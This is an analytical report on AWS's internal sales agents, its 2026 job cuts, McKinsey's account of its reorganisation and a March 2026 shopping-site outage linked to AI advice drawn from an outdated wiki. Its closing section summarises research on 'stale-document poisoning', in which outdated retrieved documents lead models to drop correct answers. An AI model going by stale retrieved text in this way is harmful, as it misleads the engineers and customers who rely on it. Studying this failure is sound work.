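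In July, AWS justified its cuts by its need to "invest, hire and optimize resources", but Jassy said that the October cuts were not financially driven. Both statements may be true, because a profitable company can move money from one group of employees to another without needing to save any overall. AWS did not say what it was spending the money on instead.

AI may also have taken over some of the work after people left, even where it was not the reason they left. Some Amazon employees told OPB that the company increasingly asked them to use AI tools to make up for missing colleagues. This would fit the accounts former AWS employees gave in March of agents aimed at the work of groups that had already shrunk.

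By December 2026 the company's public explanation had become even vaguer. Its spokesperson, Brad Glasser, said in KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) that Amazon had adjusted some teams because "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities". He did not mention AI. Grace L.'s *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (2026) reports that Amazon denied a link, but it paraphrases the denial. It also contrasts the denial with Microsoft's admission that spending on AI was one reason for its own layoffs, so Amazon may have been denying that it cut jobs to pay for AI, not that AI had taken over some of the work. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) says only that Amazon had not named AI as a direct cause. Glasser's statement leaves open whether AI had taken over some of the work, because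 a team that had handed part of its work to software would need a new structure too.

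## Field Advisor, the assistant AWS built for its sales staff

AWS sales staff type questions to Field Advisor, which can also update their records. No source identifies it as the specialist agent that The Information reported on in March 2026. This report covers it because AWS has explained how it works, while almost nothing is public about the specialist agent. The fullest account is AWS's *Powering agentic AI sales strategy with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a mid-2026 post by three employees who worked on the assistant.

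The dates suggest that Field Advisor and the specialist agent are separate products. AWS launched Field Advisor in April 2024 and was still developing the specialist agent in March 2026. However, the specialist agent could be one of the smaller agents that staff reach through Field Advisor. AWS mentions "technical analysis" among those agents' jobs but gives no details.

### Why AWS needed an agent to manage its agents

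The 2024 version was a fairly simple chatbot. *How AWS sales uses Amazon Q Business for customer engagement* (2024) explains that AWS used a ready-made service for chatbots that answer from a company's own documents. Field Advisor searched internal sales guides, first-meeting presentations and customer references, along with AWS's public blog posts and service documentation, and cited its sources so that staff could check them. It could already search the documentation that answers most of the hospital's question about encryption keys.

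AWS then built more agents for its sales staff, and by 2026 it had more than 20. They handled tasks such as scheduling meetings, recommending products, checking compliance and updating the customer relationship management (CRM) system, where sales staff record customers, contacts and deals. Staff had to know which agent to ask, keep track of several conversations and put the answers together themselves.

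An account manager preparing to meet the hospital might have asked one agent what the hospital already used, another which products to suggest and another about compliance, explaining the background each time. Using separate agents therefore involved some of the same hand-offs that slow down AWS staff.

To solve this problem, AWS rebuilt Field Advisor as a single place for sales staff to ask questions. The new version runs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which AWS also sells to customers who want to run their own agents.

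### What happens to a request

Suppose the hospital's account manager opens Field Advisor inside the CRM system and asks whether the hospital can move its patient database to AWS and keep its encryption keys. They could also ask in Slack, a workplace messaging app, or on a separate website.

A login service first confirms the account manager's identity and issues a token, a digital pass sent with the request. Every tool and agent that handles part of the request receives the same identity, so each can withhold information the account manager is not allowed to see.

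AgentCore then starts a supervisor agent, which receives the request and passes parts of it to other agents or tools. Each user's session runs in its own small virtual machine, separate from everyone else's. The supervisor uses a Claude model from Anthropic, and the model gets the question together with a list of everything it can call on:

- local tools, which look up CRM records and search AWS's internal document collections
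- remote tools, which reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to software
- specialised agents, which run separately and return their own answers

The model receives all of these in one list and in the same form. Each specialised agent has a name, a description and a space for one written question. Developers can therefore add an agent by writing a configuration entry, without changing the supervisor's code. AWS reports connecting more than 20 MCP tools this way, each within minutes rather than days.

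It also means that the supervisor could easily send a question to the wrong agent if two agents have similar descriptions. The hospital's question, for example, involves health privacy law, so the supervisor might send it to the agent for "compliance checks". AWS doesn't say whether that agent covers customers' legal duties or only the rules that AWS's own salespeople must follow.

For this question, the supervisor would probably look up the hospital's CRM record and search the documentation, and it can do both at once. If it also consults a specialised agent, it has to write that agent a question, and any details it leaves out may be lost, as happens when an architect briefs a specialist. AWS's published sample code also passes along a conversation identifier, which might let the specialised agent look up the earlier conversation.

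The document search covers product documentation, pricing guidelines and information about competitors. Separate code extracts the source references from the results and attaches them to the final reply. This is safer than asking the model to write its own references, since language models sometimes invent them. The account manager can open a cited page and confirm that it exists and covers external key stores, but may not be able to tell whether it fits the hospital's case.

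The supervisor combines the results into one reply, which appears as the model writes it. While they wait, the account manager can see which tools are running.

Staff who know which agent they want can skip the supervisor. Field Advisor then sends their question directly to that agent and shows the reply with the agent's original formatting and citations. This avoids the risk that the supervisor drops a warning, such as AWS's advice against external key stores, when it condenses the agent's answer. Staff can switch between the two methods within one conversation.

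When the head of IT asks what happens if the internet connection goes down, the account manager can type that in as a follow-up question without repeating anything. The system stores the model's processing of the conversation for up to an hour, so the model only has to process what is new.

### Approval before a record changes

After the meeting, the account manager might ask Field Advisor to record that the hospital wants to keep its own keys and to create a follow-up task. Field Advisor shows the account manager the proposed changes and waits for approval before making them. It also pauses before reading some sensitive customer data, for example to have the user acknowledge a data access agreement.

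Ordinary code, rather than the model, enforces these pauses. When the model requests a tool that would alter a record, the code interrupts the run, saves its state and sends the user the proposed change. The run continues once the user has answered. If a specialised agent needs permission, Field Advisor passes the request to the user, who answers it in the same Slack or CRM window as any other request.

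The account manager is a good person to make this check because they were at the meeting and know what the hospital asked for. They are less able to check technical answers, and AWS describes no approval step for those. AWS could have a specialist approve them, but the hospital would then have to wait for a specialist again.

People may also approve changes less carefully as the number of changes grows. A manager quoted by AWS used Field Advisor to help validate nearly 450 customer accounts and said it reduced errors. AWS does not explain how people approved those changes, but anyone who had to approve 450 of them one by one would probably stop reading closely well before the end.

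### Memory and broken tools

Field Advisor's short-term memory holds the full history of one conversation. Its long-term memory holds the user's preferences, along with summaries and important facts from earlier conversations. If the account manager returns the following week, Field Advisor may already have a note that the hospital wants to hold its own keys.

Such a note can save time, but it can also become outdated, for example if the hospital's board drops the requirement. AWS doesn't say how Field Advisor corrects or deletes old facts, and an account manager who never sees the note may not think to correct it.

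A language model can only work with a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, Field Advisor replaces the older messages with a summary. It also shortens very long tool results before the model reads them. Both steps let a long conversation continue, but they can lose details. For example, a summary might mention that an external key store is possible but omit the 35-millisecond limit that determines whether it is practical.

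Tools can also fail because a database is down or a remote system does not respond. If one tool fails repeatedly while Field Advisor is working on a request, the software stops calling it and carries on with the others. This mechanism, called a circuit breaker, prevents one broken system from holding up the whole reply.

For some questions, though, an incomplete answer is worse than none. If the CRM look-up failed, the supervisor could still produce a sensible general reply about encryption keys, but it would not take into account which database software the hospital runs. The account manager would realise this only if the reply mentioned the missing information, and AWS does not say that it would.

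### How AWS measures the quality of answers

AWS records what happens during every request, including each call to a model, a tool or another agent. It scores these records with AgentCore Evaluations, a testing service it also sells. According to AWS's *Evaluators*, the service's built-in scores come from language models that judge the records against written criteria.

For Field Advisor, AWS measures four things:

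- answer relevance, roughly whether the reply deals with the question
- context precision, roughly whether the search found useful passages
- action correctness, roughly whether the agent did the right thing
- faithfulness, whether the sources support the reply

This list does not include factual accuracy, though the service can score it. AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*, a reference page for programmers, defines "faithfulness" as whether the context or sources support the response, and "correctness", a separate measure, as whether the information is factually accurate. A reply that accurately repeats an outdated document can score well for faithfulness and still be wrong.

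Even a correctness score would come from a model. If the judge model is no more accurate about encryption than the model that wrote the answer, it could mark the same mistake as correct. Developers can reduce this risk by supplying answers they know to be right. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) describes a feature that compares an agent's responses with such reference answers.

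The team tests Field Advisor on both live questions and prepared sets. AWS advises other companies to start with live questions, because real users ask things that test writers don't think of. This is a sensible way to find unexpected failures, but live questions don't come with reference answers, and AWS does not say whether its prepared sets include them. Specialists are best able to write the answers to hard questions, such as those about encryption, so measuring properly how well the agent does their work would take up some of their time.

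AWS describes stricter checks for another of its assistants, NarrateAI, which answers questions about business performance for more than 4,000 of the company's leaders and managers. AWS reports that before the user sees any reply, NarrateAI compares the reply's numbers with the source data and confirms that the user's own business report supports the claims. Ordinary software does much of the arithmetic, because language models can get it wrong.

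This kind of check works for sales figures because the correct number is in a database. It would also work for some technical facts, such as whether a service is on the list of those eligible for patient data. It would not work for advice on whether the hospital should run its own key equipment, because no database contains the right answer. Field Advisor filters its replies for harmful or off-topic content before showing them, but it does not filter them for mistakes.

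### What the reported results cover

AWS says its staff have sent Field Advisor more than 120,000 prompts and that it saves some of them up to two hours a week. AWS also says the assistant's latency, the time a user waits for a response, is 41% lower than the previous system's.

The 120,000 prompts, which AWS counts "since launch", probably go back only to the launch of the rebuilt version. Staff had asked the original Field Advisor "hundreds of thousands of questions" by late 2024, so a count from April 2024 would be higher. AWS gives no start date for the newer count, so the number of prompts per week can't be worked out. AWS says the system supports thousands of people. If 4,000 had used it, they would have averaged 30 prompts each. Some of those would be follow-ups or second attempts after a poor reply, so the number of finished tasks must be lower.

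The two-hour figure applies only to the part of Field Advisor that creates and updates records, and only to a group AWS calls "large-scale sales representatives", which may mean those who look after many customers. The figure is a maximum ("up to"), and AWS doesn't give an average or say whether it measured the time or asked staff to estimate it.

A saving of two hours a week is plausible. In the survey that AWS described in 2024, sales teams estimated that they spent at least 20% of their time on administrative tasks. That is at least eight hours of a 40-hour week, so Field Advisor would save a quarter of that time or less. But this saving comes from spending less time updating records. AWS has published no estimate of how much time Field Advisor saves when it answers a technical question, or of how many such questions no longer reach a specialist.

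The latency figure shows that the new system is faster but doesn't give its actual response times. A reply that used to take 10 seconds would now take 5.9, and one that took a minute would take about 35 seconds. All of these times would be much shorter than the wait for a specialist, so the improvement probably matters more to people who use Field Advisor all day than to the hospital.

AWS has not published any accuracy figures for Field Advisor. It also does not describe a comparison group of similar salespeople who did the same work over the same period without the assistant. Without such a group, it is hard to separate the assistant's effect from other changes in AWS's sales organisation, including the job cuts and the wider reorganisation of sales work around agents. Enthusiastic users may also have been efficient before they had the tool.

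AWS also has a commercial reason to choose flattering numbers, since the post explains how other companies can build something similar with AWS products and ends by suggesting that they contact their AWS account team. The figures may still be true, but an average would have been more informative than a maximum, and AWS may well have one.

### Why hours saved are not jobs removed

Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week. If 1,000 salespeople each saved the full two hours, they would free 2,000 hours a week, equal to the hours of 50 full-time employees. If they saved half an hour on average, the total would be 500 hours, equal to 12.5 full-time employees.

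The 2,000 hours saved each week are spread across 1,000 salespeople, at about 24 minutes per person per day, and all of them still have customers to call and contracts to negotiate. AWS therefore could not dismiss 50 people without losing something. To cut 50 jobs, managers would have to divide those salespeople's customers among the other 950, each of whom would take on about 5% more work. Many customers would get a new account manager who did not know them.

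Salespeople may also use the time they save for work they couldn't fit in before. AWS quotes a solutions architect who saved at least 15 minutes on one customer by having Field Advisor turn meeting notes into CRM tasks. The architect spent that time on a fuller proposal that dealt with the customer's technical requirements. Better proposals might win more business, and AWS would then need more people to handle it.

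AWS writes long strategy documents, called account plans, about its established customers. In *How AWS Sales uses generative AI to streamline account planning* (2025), AWS reported that in 2024 an account manager needed up to 40 hours to write one. AWS then released a drafting assistant that staff open through Field Advisor. One manager saved at least 15 hours on a plan. At that rate, someone with ten such customers could save 150 hours, or almost four working weeks.

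Another manager quoted in the same post looked after several medium-sized customers and had struggled to write detailed plans for all of them. With the assistant, they could quickly draft a basic plan for each customer and then improve the ones that mattered most. Part of the benefit was additional plans, which a count of hours saved would not include. AWS picked both quotations, so they show that each outcome can happen but not which is more common.

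Saved hours can still reduce jobs over time. If 50 of the 1,000 salespeople resigned in a year, AWS might not replace them because the others had time to spare. It would then employ fewer people without laying anyone off or filing a WARN notice. A growing sales team might also handle 5% more customers without hiring. Either way, the people affected would be applicants AWS never hired, who would not appear on any list of layoffs.

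Field Advisor's published saving is a small part of each salesperson's week. An agent that answered routine technical questions could save each specialist a much larger share of their time, because many account managers send their questions to the same few specialists.

### The assistant for customer information

AWS's sales organisation has another assistant, the Customer Agent and Knowledge Engine (CAKE), for finding out about customers. It is meant to reduce the time salespeople spend preparing for meetings, which could include hours going through separate screens for revenue, product use and support requests. AWS's *Build unified intelligence with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes the sample question "What are the top expansion opportunities for this customer?", meaning what else AWS could sell them.

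CAKE also has a supervisor agent with five tools. One searches a network of connections between customers, contacts, deals and AWS services. Three others look up figures calculated in advance, search account plans and salespeople's notes, and search the web. The fifth determines what the user may see before CAKE retrieves anything, and applies those limits to the database searches themselves. A sales representative can see only customers in their own territory, while a regional manager sees combined figures for the region.

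AWS says that CAKE can explain why something is happening at a customer as well as what is happening. This is partly because its network stores reasons alongside the figures. If the hospital starts using more storage, CAKE can store the rate of increase with the business reason from the account plan. The explanation therefore depends on the plan being accurate, and if the account manager guessed at the reason, CAKE would repeat the guess.

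The evidence for CAKE has much the same gaps as the evidence for Field Advisor. AWS's reported response time of under 10 seconds comes from load tests, which check how a system handles many requests at once. The claim that CAKE cut searching "from hours to seconds" comes from user surveys and comments. AWS gives no accuracy figure for CAKE either. CAKE refreshes its internal data on a schedule, so an answer may miss changes at the customer since the last refresh.

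Field Advisor comes closer than CAKE to answering a specialist's questions. It searches product documentation and can pass a request to agents for product recommendations or technical analysis. CAKE could tell the account manager how much the hospital spends and what colleagues have written about it, but it would need a web search to explain how an external key store works. The ideal assistant for the hospital would combine the two, since the right advice depends on both how AWS's services work and what the hospital already has.

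AWS's 2024 list of Field Advisor's sources consisted of sales material and public content, and its 2026 description adds pricing guidelines and information about competitors. Neither includes specialists' replies to earlier customers or their notes on designs that failed. If the specialist agent uses such material, the biggest difference between the two agents could be the documents they search.

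## How AWS reorganised its sales work around agents

While AWS was building assistants such as Field Advisor, it was also changing how its sales staff divide their work and share information. The consulting firm McKinsey published the fullest account of those changes in August 2026, alongside a conversation with Greg Pearson, AWS's vice president of global sales.

McKinsey has an interest in the story. AWS is one of its alliance partners, and the two run a joint venture of sorts, the Amazon McKinsey Group, which helps other companies reorganise. McKinsey said at the group's launch that its commercial model was tied to results and that it was looking for projects worth $1 billion or more to the client. McKinsey also calls AWS's experience a "powerful proof point" for Rewired, its own method for changing companies with AI. But *Forming alliances for impact in the age of generative AI* shows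 that McKinsey also has alliances with Google Cloud and Microsoft, so it has more reason to argue that reorganising a company around AI pays off than to flatter AWS's technology. The figures on AWS's results come from AWS, and McKinsey attributes many of them with phrases such as "AWS estimates".

### More than 200 tools and 40 systems

AWS had grown quickly for two decades and let its teams build whatever they needed, and it ended up with more than 200 internal tools. Getting from a possible sale to payment involved more than 40 systems, and data in different places had different owners and definitions. If one system counted the hospital as a single customer and another counted each of its clinics, two salespeople could look up its spending and get different totals, and somebody would have to work out which was right.

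Customers noticed the delays. The financial institution that complained about AWS's hand-offs between experts had got an answer within two hours from a competitor that McKinsey describes as "AI-enabled". AI may explain only part of the difference in speed, since a smaller company also has fewer products to choose from and fewer people to consult.

AWS began simplifying its data and definitions before it had many agents. It merged hundreds of data sets into 20, settled on one definition each for terms such as revenue, and standardised more than 75 definitions of sales roles. By early 2025 teams across AWS were experimenting with their own agents, and the company saw that this could recreate the same clutter. It introduced common standards, weekly meetings called "AI Across AWS", and a registry where staff can look up existing agents.

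The clutter of tools may return anyway. AWS has developed roughly 4,000 MCP servers, which are connectors that let language models use other software. Connectors that follow one standard are easier to combine than 200 unrelated tools, but somebody still has to maintain them all.

### How AWS chose work for agents

AWS runs an annual Field Time Allocation Study of how its field staff, who deal with customers and partners, spend their time. To redesign the work, AWS broke about 35 roles, held by 39,905 people, down into core functions. It then looked for functions in which agents could reduce manual effort, and considered which work "truly required human involvement". AWS decided that agents could take over meeting preparation and administrative work.

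Splitting jobs into functions lets people in different roles use the same agent. Account managers and solutions architects, for example, both have to read up on a customer before a meeting, so both can use an agent that writes briefings. If AWS had designed a separate agent for each job title, it might have built the same thing many times.

The 60,000 people reported in 2023 included everyone in sales, marketing and services, and McKinsey does not say which of them count as field staff. The figure of 39,905 therefore does not show that the sales organisation has shrunk.

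AWS has not published the study's results. In a survey it described in 2024, field teams reported spending roughly a third of their time preparing for conversations with customers and another 20% or more on administration. Together that is about 21 hours of a 40-hour week. If the same were true of all 39,905 people, preparation alone would take up the time of about 13,300 full-time employees. These were the teams' own estimates, though, and agents could not recover all of that time, because salespeople also get to know customers by reading about them.

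Staff also found good uses for agents that the study had missed. One account manager heard about a customer's new priority over dinner, used an agent that night to build a demonstration, and presented it at the customer's conference the next day. A time study was unlikely to reveal this use because it measures what people already do, and few account managers were building demonstrations overnight.

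### What the study says about specialists

McKinsey does not discuss specialists as a group or say whether the 39,905 people include them. It quotes account managers and a solutions architect, and comes closest to specialists' work when it mentions hand-offs between experts. McKinsey may say little about specialists because Pearson does not run them. In 2024 Matt Garman put global sales under Pearson and moved the specialists to an organisation led by Ruba Borno, according to CRN's *AWS’ New CEO Garman Unveils Leadership Changes*.

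Specialists presumably also prepare for meetings and update records, so the same changes would help them. Better shared records would also shorten hand-offs. The solutions architect told McKinsey: "I get the complete context instantly. No 30-minute download." A security specialist with the same records could start on the hospital's question already knowing which database the hospital runs and what it has told AWS before. The specialist could then help more hospitals in a week, but would still have to answer each question personally.

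The specialist agent goes further by answering the question itself. McKinsey's account has no evidence on how well that works, but it shows that AWS also had a way to reduce the waits while keeping the specialist in the conversation.

AWS could apply the same method to specialists' jobs, but hours are a poor measure of what a specialist contributes. Suppose a specialist spends 20 minutes on the hospital's question and discovers that the "requirement" to keep its own keys is only a habit. A time study would record 20 minutes of answering technical questions, but not that the hospital avoided buying and running key equipment it did not need. If AWS gave all such questions to an agent because they looked routine, it could lose these discoveries without noticing, since the next year's study would show only that specialists spent less time on questions.

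AWS can also revise its decision about which work needs a person. It repeats the study every year and the models keep improving, so a decision to give agents only preparation and administration one year is weak evidence of what AWS will decide the next.

### The reported gains

McKinsey's figures rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Reported gain | Basis |
|---|---|
| About seven hours less spent preparing a customer strategy, per engagement | AWS's estimate |
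| 30% more sales opportunities created and 44% more launched | An initial pilot |
| A nearly 4.5-fold increase in the conversion of qualified sales leads | An initial pilot |
| Roughly twice the average rate of people opening emails | AWS's emails from May to July 2026, compared with industry benchmarks |
| Nearly $77 million in additional possible sales | One agent's analysis of one business segment |

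The seven-hour saving is hard to interpret because McKinsey does not define an "engagement". It would be large for a single meeting but small for a year's work with a customer. The account plans that took up to 40 hours in 2024 may be part of the same preparation. AWS's goal for those is a "zero-touch" planner that would write the entire plan.

In the pilot with 30% more opportunities, the number launched rose by even more. An opportunity is a record of a possible sale, so an agent that makes records easy to create could raise the count without bringing in any business. But if "launched" has its usual meaning at AWS, that the customer's project is running and AWS has started charging for it, some of the additional opportunities did bring in business. With the pilot's gains, a sales team that normally creates 100 opportunities and launches 50 would create 130 and launch 72, raising the share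 launched from 50% to about 55%.

There are other explanations. Large cloud deals can take many months, so some of the projects launched during the pilot may have begun before it. McKinsey doesn't say how many people took part, how AWS chose them, how long the pilot lasted or whom AWS compared them with.

The email comparison is even weaker because it compares AWS's emails with other companies', so it can't separate the effect of the agents from that of AWS's name. A comparison with AWS's own emails from the year before would have been more useful. The $77 million is what AWS might earn if customers agree to buy. Even if they all did, it would be about 0.05% of AWS's 2026 sales rate of $150 billion a year.

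### Adoption, setup and the missing link to revenue

AWS's main difficulty is showing that adoption and productivity gains produce measurable business value. Its teams used to measure each tool separately, which made the tools hard to compare. AWS now combines usage data, time spent on tasks and business results, and runs A/B tests that compare people who have a tool with people who do not. McKinsey reports that AWS still struggles to show business value despite these changes.

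That admission is a reason to treat the pilot results as promising rather than typical. If AWS does not know what its staff achieve with the hours they save, it will also struggle to work out how many staff it could do without.

More than 90% of the intended users adopted one tool for finding new customers, but after AWS opened it to a wider group, overall adoption seemed to stall below 50%. The new group did a different kind of work, which the tool did not support. For example, if 900 of 1,000 intended users had adopted the tool, and AWS then added 1,000 others, of whom 50 used it, adoption would have fallen to 47.5% without anyone giving it up. Overall adoption can therefore be low even if the tool works well for a few people, and it might be high only because AWS counted just those people.

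Even people who could have benefited from agents often did not know which one to use, or when. They also had to connect agents and set up permissions before they saw any benefit. AWS wants to solve this by putting everything in one place, but two products may have that role. AWS rebuilt Field Advisor as the single point of contact for sales staff, while McKinsey describes Quick, a desktop application, as the "unified entry point" for AWS employees.

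These problems could limit the specialist agent too. An account manager on the phone with the hospital's head of IT will not stop to configure permissions. If messaging a human specialist is easier than using the agent, the specialist's workload will stay the same however good the agent is.

AWS has asked enthusiastic staff to help their colleagues, and it trains managers to use the tools themselves. Some leaders have made AI reporting tools compulsory in weekly and monthly business reviews. This will raise usage but make it a weaker measure of whether people find the tools helpful.

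McKinsey's account is more believable because it discusses these problems, but the problems are also good for its business, since a company that expects trouble getting staff to use AI is more likely to hire a consultant. McKinsey adds that leading organisations invest up to five times more in "change management", a service it sells.

AWS now gives customers much the same advice. In December 2026 its marketing chief, Julia White, said customers had been putting agents into their existing processes and "actually not getting really better results". She said she saw "huge demand" for partner companies that can help customers redesign those processes (Millward, 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026*).

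### The agents for partner companies

AWS's partners, which include consultancies, resellers and software makers, often sell their own products or services together with AWS's. AWS calls this co-selling. A consultancy that hoped to move the hospital's database could register the deal on Partner Central, AWS's website for partners. AWS's salespeople might then help win the deal, or AWS might pay part of the cost.

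On 16 March 2026, eight days before The Information's report on the specialist agent, AWS (2026) released a set of agents for this work. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president responsible for partner services, gave the reason in Channel Insider's *AWS Brings AI Sales Agents to Partner Central* (2026). Partners had sent AWS millions of possible deals in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. Most lacked important information, and AWS staff spent hours chasing it.

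With the agents, the consultancy can upload its notes from a meeting with the hospital. According to AWS's *Partner Central agents MCP Server*, the agent then picks out the customer's name, the scope of the project and the expected closing date, and adds details about the hospital from the public web. It checks the draft against AWS's requirements and creates the record once the consultancy approves it. It can also look for a suitable AWS funding programme, estimate the amount and draft the application. The consultancy can also ask which of its deals need attention that week, or why it has been losing deals. The agent can see only the consultancy's own deals. Partners can use it from their own CRM systems.

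The agent depends on the information partners give it. In an AWS walkthrough, a user asks it to update a deal from Slack messages, and it replies that it has no access to Slack. Partners have to paste in the text or build another agent to fetch it.

The evidence of benefits is thin, as it is for AWS's internal tools. Channel Dive reports that WatchGuard, a cybersecurity company, finished work in minutes that had taken days. Julia Chen, who runs AWS's core partner business, says in CRN's *AWS Launches AI Agents On Partner Central To Simplify Funding* that the agents can cut administrative time by "upward of 40 percent". Neither article explains how the savings were measured.

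The partner agents and the specialist agent are easy to confuse because both help people sell AWS services and both became news in the same month. EMARKETER treats them as separate tools, and what is known about them supports that:

| | Partner Central agents | Specialist agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Sales staff at partner companies | AWS's own sales staff |
| Main purpose | Registering deals, finding funding, planning the next step | Answering customers' technical questions |
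| Status in March 2026 | On general release | In development |
| Information used | The partner's deals and documents, public web pages, AWS's sales rules and programmes | Specialists' knowledge from across AWS, source unspecified |

There is some overlap. Yanchyshyn describes partners arriving at meetings with "technical requirements already mapped, compliance considerations flagged". For the hospital, that might mean a note that patient data requires a special contract with AWS. But none of the sample requests in AWS's documentation is about how an AWS service works, so a partner with a hard question about external key stores would probably still need to ask a person.

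Mistakes are also easier to catch in the partner agents' work than in technical answers, because the consultancy was at the meeting and knows whether details such as the closing date are right.

The partner agents take over work that AWS employees used to do. Yanchyshyn said they "free up our teams to focus on strategic work", and AWS said something similar about specialists a week later. The January job cuts included some partner sales managers, but AWS didn't release the agents until March. Those managers may have lost their jobs because AWS expected software to do part of their work, or for unrelated reasons.

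Some of the savings fall outside AWS. In December 2026, AWS added tools to Partner Central for planning marketing campaigns and matching partners' lists of target customers with AWS's own records. *AWS' 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Chen as saying that partners can now write a customer case study in less than 10 minutes, where before they sometimes had to hire an agency. Any business agencies lost as a result would not appear in AWS's staff numbers.

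### When software decides who gets a salesperson

In June 2026 AWS began using the partner agents to help decide which deals its staff would support. AWS (2026) announced that the agents would assess every deal as soon as a partner submitted it, so partners would no longer wait for a manual review. Each deal now takes one of three routes: an AWS sales team works on it directly, the agent helps the partner improve the submission so that a team is more likely to join, or the partner runs the deal without an AWS team but with the agent's support.

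The choice depends largely on an "Opportunity Quality Score", which AWS's salespeople can see too. In *Sell smarter with AWS*, Thayer and Kandaswamy advise partners to raise the score by describing the customer's needs precisely, keeping the expected revenue and next steps up to date, and listing the AWS services involved. The score changes as partners edit their submissions, and the agent suggests improvements.

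This makes sense if a careful submission is a sign of a serious deal. But the advice leaves out how technically difficult the project is. A consultancy could write a perfect submission for a simple website and a poor one for the hospital's database, where it doesn't yet understand the encryption problem and most needs AWS's help. The sales team might then be assigned to the website. Partners will also learn what raises the score, especially with an agent to coach them, so the score may come to measure how well they write submissions.

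AWS has not said it will ration specialists' time this way. If it did, whether the hospital spoke to a specialist could depend on how well an account manager wrote the request. Danny Banks of WatchGuard praised the partner agents but said closer work with AWS's salespeople "remains our ultimate objective".

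## When an agent answers from outdated documents

On 11 March 2026, Amazon said that an AI tool had given one of its engineers bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, which employees write and edit. The engineer followed the advice, which contributed to one of several failures of Amazon's shopping site that month. Amazon says AWS had no part in these failures. But the specialist agent also answers employees' questions from knowledge their colleagues have collected, so it could give bad advice if that knowledge is outdated.

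### The failures of early March

On Monday 2 March, shoppers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On Thursday 5 March, the website and app failed for about six hours, and customers could not pay, see prices or open their accounts. Techzine attributes that failure to a software code error. The Financial Times counted four serious incidents in one week, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026).

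Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, reviewed the failures at a weekly technology meeting on 10 March and made attendance compulsory. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter, but the reference was deleted before the meeting.

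Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. It added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS, pointed out that this was Amazon's second public correction of the newspaper in three weeks and said the company's communications had gone from "informing" to "coping".

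The two accounts conflict less than they seem. An "AI-assisted change" could include code that an engineer wrote by hand after asking an AI tool for advice. The deleted line also covered several months, while Amazon's denial covered about a week.

Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and described a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far, but by its own account the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. At least four things went wrong: the page was out of date, the tool relied on it, the engineer believed the tool, and nothing contained the mistake. Amazon blamed the engineer's error and the failure to contain it, but the outdated page and the tool's reliance on it matter more for the specialist agent.

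Amazon has not said which outage this was, what the advice was or how old the page was. It said the tool "inferred" the advice, so the mistake may not have appeared explicitly in the wiki.

### The checks Amazon added

The Financial Times reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

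Other reports describe broader checks. In a note obtained by CNBC, Treadwell wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. This rule would be consistent with Amazon's denial if it applied to every change, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Amazon confirmed only that it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

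A second reviewer helps only if that person knows something the first did not. Someone who checks the change by asking the same tool will probably get the same bad advice.

### Why a model follows an old document

An outdated document can lead a language model to give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly without the document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. They asked models each question without any documents, then repeated the questions a model had answered correctly, this time with an outdated document attached.

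In one test of about 50 questions per model, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When the researchers told the models to follow the document, those shares rose to 66% and 75%. With the same instruction, the models abandoned fewer of their correct answers to software questions, 17% to 35%. These questions were the closest to the ones AWS's agent answers. Llama and Qwen are older open models, but the much newer GPT-5.5 also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

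Telling a model to follow its documents worked in 97% to 100% of trials when the documents were up to date, so developers have good reason to do it. Telling the model to distrust its documents would lose much of that benefit.

Search by meaning does not reliably put the current page first, as with AWS's two conflicting pages on patient data. Software that tracks versions can help. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites one such system that answered 90% of questions about changing documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found that ordinary retrieval gave the outdated fact 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer. His own product cut this to almost zero, though he has an obvious interest in that result.

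Favouring newer documents helps a little. Ahmed and colleagues reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when they ranked documents partly by date, but wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. An outdated page can also look new if someone has recently made a minor edit, such as correcting a spelling mistake.

Stating when the old advice stopped applying worked far better. The researchers showed models the same document with two dates for the question, one before the advice expired and one after. Dates alone changed the answers only slightly. When the text also gave the expiry date, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. AWS could add an expiry date to the old blog post that says its key service is not eligible for patient data, but someone would first have to know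 that the post is wrong.

### Who keeps the documents up to date

The person who knows that a page is outdated is often a specialist. A security specialist may remember when the key service became eligible and ignore the old post. While specialists answer the questions, the post does little harm, so nobody has much reason to fix it. The agent doesn't have the specialist's memory. If the specialist leaves, AWS loses the knowledge of which pages to ignore, and the old post stays up.

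The agent could free the remaining specialists to maintain the documents if AWS keeps enough of them. In the earlier example, the agent saves ten specialists 40% of their week, or 160 hours in total. A quarter of that is enough for one person to work on the documents full-time. If AWS keeps only six of the ten, they have no time left for the documents.

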